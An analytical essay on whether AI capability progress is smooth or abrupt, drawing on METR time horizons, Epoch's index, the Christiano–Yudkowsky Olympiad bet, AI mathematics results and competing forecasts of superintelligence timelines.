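AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is of little use here. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would require a gain of 140 points, almost three times the total gain since GPT-4. In a field that moves this fast, a six-month lead can matter more than ten years did in computer Go.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimates each model's chance of success with a curve of this form:

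chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of two-hour tasks, and if β is 1, it succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to half an hour.

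The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the period and the tasks. METR (2026) published new estimates in January for the same models, using a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. For the period since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential growth has continued, with a doubling time of four months.

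Yudkowsky suggested in 2016 that the next warning sign might be an abrupt jump in machines' ability to program. METR's time-horizon series partly supports this, because Epoch found a one-off gain and faster growth in it when reasoning models arrived. But a jump like AlphaGo's would have been far larger. If it had brought ten years of progress at once, at one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have doubled nearly 19 times, going from one minute to most of a year of non-stop work.

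The choice of scale matters as much here as it did with Elo and stones. On a logarithmic scale the horizons lie close to a straight line, but equal steps on that scale aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A model that improved at a constant pace would seem to leap through the first range and then slow down.

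The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also can't test every model promptly and skips some releases. These gaps can make steady progress look like a jump.

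### A second change of pace

The date of the first acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 on its own index, and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, but methods for finding a break in the trend differ.

There may now be a second one. After months of work inside Anthropic, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

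METR's chart included unreleased models, and readers disagreed about its shape. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew it several ways and suspected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the user concedes that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasting because a jump from building a larger model may not happen again soon, whereas a steeper slope that comes from AI doing research could keep getting steeper, as in the simple model of self-improvement in the last section.

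Outsiders can't settle whether general AI has progressed more like chess or like Go. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. DeepMind's private work on AlphaGo left the same kind of gap in the public record of Go AI, but in Anthropic's case an outside group, METR, has at least seen the private results.

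The public scores are also weak evidence of a faster pace. A rise from 162.5 in June to 174 in November would be roughly 25 points a year, compared with 14 on Epoch's fitted line, but there are only two scores, and the scale seems to have shifted between them.

### Averages and single skills

Hanson argued that sudden advances in narrow skills average out over a wide range of tasks. The Epoch index is such an average, so it is smooth partly because of how it is constructed. It also leans towards work that a computer can check. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and all three mainly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but there was only a year of earlier data for comparison.

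Models do much worse where success depends on judgement. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index.

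*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon extrapolated from the Epoch index is 33 times the one OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at METR's rate. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Real work differs from benchmark tasks in many ways, so the ratio is not a precise measure of the lag, but it is too large to ignore.

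Chess shows that a general model's skill at one task can be far from its average across tasks. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), Mathieu Acher estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives, played at a rating of about 1,750, though it tried an illegal move in 16% of games. Dedicated programs would have reached that rating around 1972 if they had gained 50 points a year from Mac Hack's 1,523 in 1967. GPT-4 was a much stronger model in general but played chess more erratically. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general models on the website Kaggle, and Magnus Carlsen put its rating at around 1,200. The best dedicated engine was rated about 3,700 on the championship's list that year.

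These ratings predate most of the progress described above, and newer models may well play much better. The low scores also weren't caused by a limit of the neural networks. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a transformer on ten million games annotated by Stockfish, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. General models played poorly mainly because few developers cared whether they played well, and an AI agent that needs a strong move can run Stockfish anyway.

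Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that bears more directly on how AI learns. It tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it, and they struggled to do so. AlphaGo Zero did get better at Go by playing, but it played millions of practice games.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent months looking for a question they could both make predictions about, and they found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, secondary-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. The two men disagreed about how likely it was that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal. Christiano recorded the terms in a February 2022 post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano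 put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

No money was at stake. Christiano said that Yudkowsky would deserve "1 bit" of credit if he won, because Yudkowsky had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano had. Christiano expected that a gold medal would raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so the less likely of Christiano's two events didn't happen.

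The result surprised people who remembered the odds from 2022 more than those who had followed the field. In July 2024 DeepMind's specialised systems had scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A seven-point gain over the next year was a historic first because it crossed the gold threshold. The bet is still fair evidence against Christiano's forecast, which had to cover all the progress since 2022, but it's weaker evidence of a jump.

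### Famous problems

Progress after the gold medal was even faster. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes most of the sequence:

| Date | What AI could do in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved few problems in a high-school competition |
| July 2025 | Won gold at the Olympiad |
| Early 2026 | Solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of which nobody may have seriously tried |
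| October 2026 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers |

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge produced the last proof, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

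AI's progress in mathematics was as abrupt as Deep Blue's victory if measured by famous problems solved, with none for decades and then two within weeks. But that measure is also pass-or-fail, like winning a chess match. Epoch's continuous index of mathematics best fit the same pattern as for general ability, two straight lines with a one-off gain and a faster rate once reasoning models arrived. Epoch published that analysis in April 2026, before the most famous results.

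Progress in the following months is also hard to measure because there is little room left on the scale. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. With only 2% left to gain, a small improvement and an enormous one could produce nearly the same score. Chess ratings had a similar problem when the best programs began to draw nearly all their games.

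Patel's sequence also makes early progress look steeper than it was, because it follows general models and leaves out DeepMind's specialised systems of 2024. Those systems were a visible step between struggling with school competitions and winning gold. The Swedish chess list similarly made Deep Blue's advance look steeper by omitting Deep Thought.

General AI's progress is best described as a quick crossing of the human range. In about three and a half years, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to proofs that no human mathematician had managed. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross their range, and Go programs took more than 30. Researchers could have seen the steeper trend from late 2024, but a forecaster in 2022 could not have fitted it because the models that produced it didn't exist yet.

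But mathematicians do more than prove things. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or discover important new fields. AI has crossed the human range in solving stated problems, which is the part of mathematics most like Go because a computer can check a proof as reliably as it can count the territory on a board. A model can therefore practise on its own with automatic feedback.

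### The lead between laboratories

In Go, DeepMind led everyone else for perhaps one to three years. To measure similar leads among general models, the table gives the time until another company released a model with a higher Epoch score.

| Leading model | Released | First higher score from another company | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11.6 months |
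| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3.4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 1.5 months |

Only GPT-4's lead comes close to DeepMind's. The scores have error margins of several points, so some of these dates could easily be off by a few months. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, but its rivals were rarely far behind. By Globaia's count, the record has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. The best Chinese model in Epoch's data, Kimi K3 from July 2026, scored 157.3, a level Epoch's line had reached five months earlier.

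This is much more like the industry Christiano described than the single project Yudkowsky feared. That may change if AI starts doing most of the research, because the company with the best private model would then also have the best researchers. Released models can't reveal such a lead. If the rate of progress doubled, a four-month lead would also represent as much progress as an eight-month lead did before.

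### How forecasters read the record

AI's work in mathematics led Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, to shorten his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research needs systems that combine known ideas and try them persistently, which the mathematical systems already do well. Mathematicians want theories that help people understand, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can find out by running an experiment.

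METR's assessment moved others in the same direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

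Christiano has moved furthest from the popular idea of a gradualist. In an interview Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. World output has not doubled over any recent four-year interval, so if superintelligence came in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, his own 2018 test would count the takeoff as fast, even if the lines on Epoch's chart had been straight.

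Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, interprets the same evidence more cautiously. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance of explosive feedback from software alone over the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that successive improvements in AI could keep getting much more out of a fixed supply of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

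Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute how far the mathematical results generalise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on organisations' ability to change than on AI's capability. AI research is only partly checkable, though Patel would reply that it belongs with the checkable tasks. A company can measure whether a model trains faster, but choosing what to work on takes the kind of judgement METR tested when it had models design evaluations, and the models failed that test.

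Some of this disagreement will be easier to judge in a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that in the same year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
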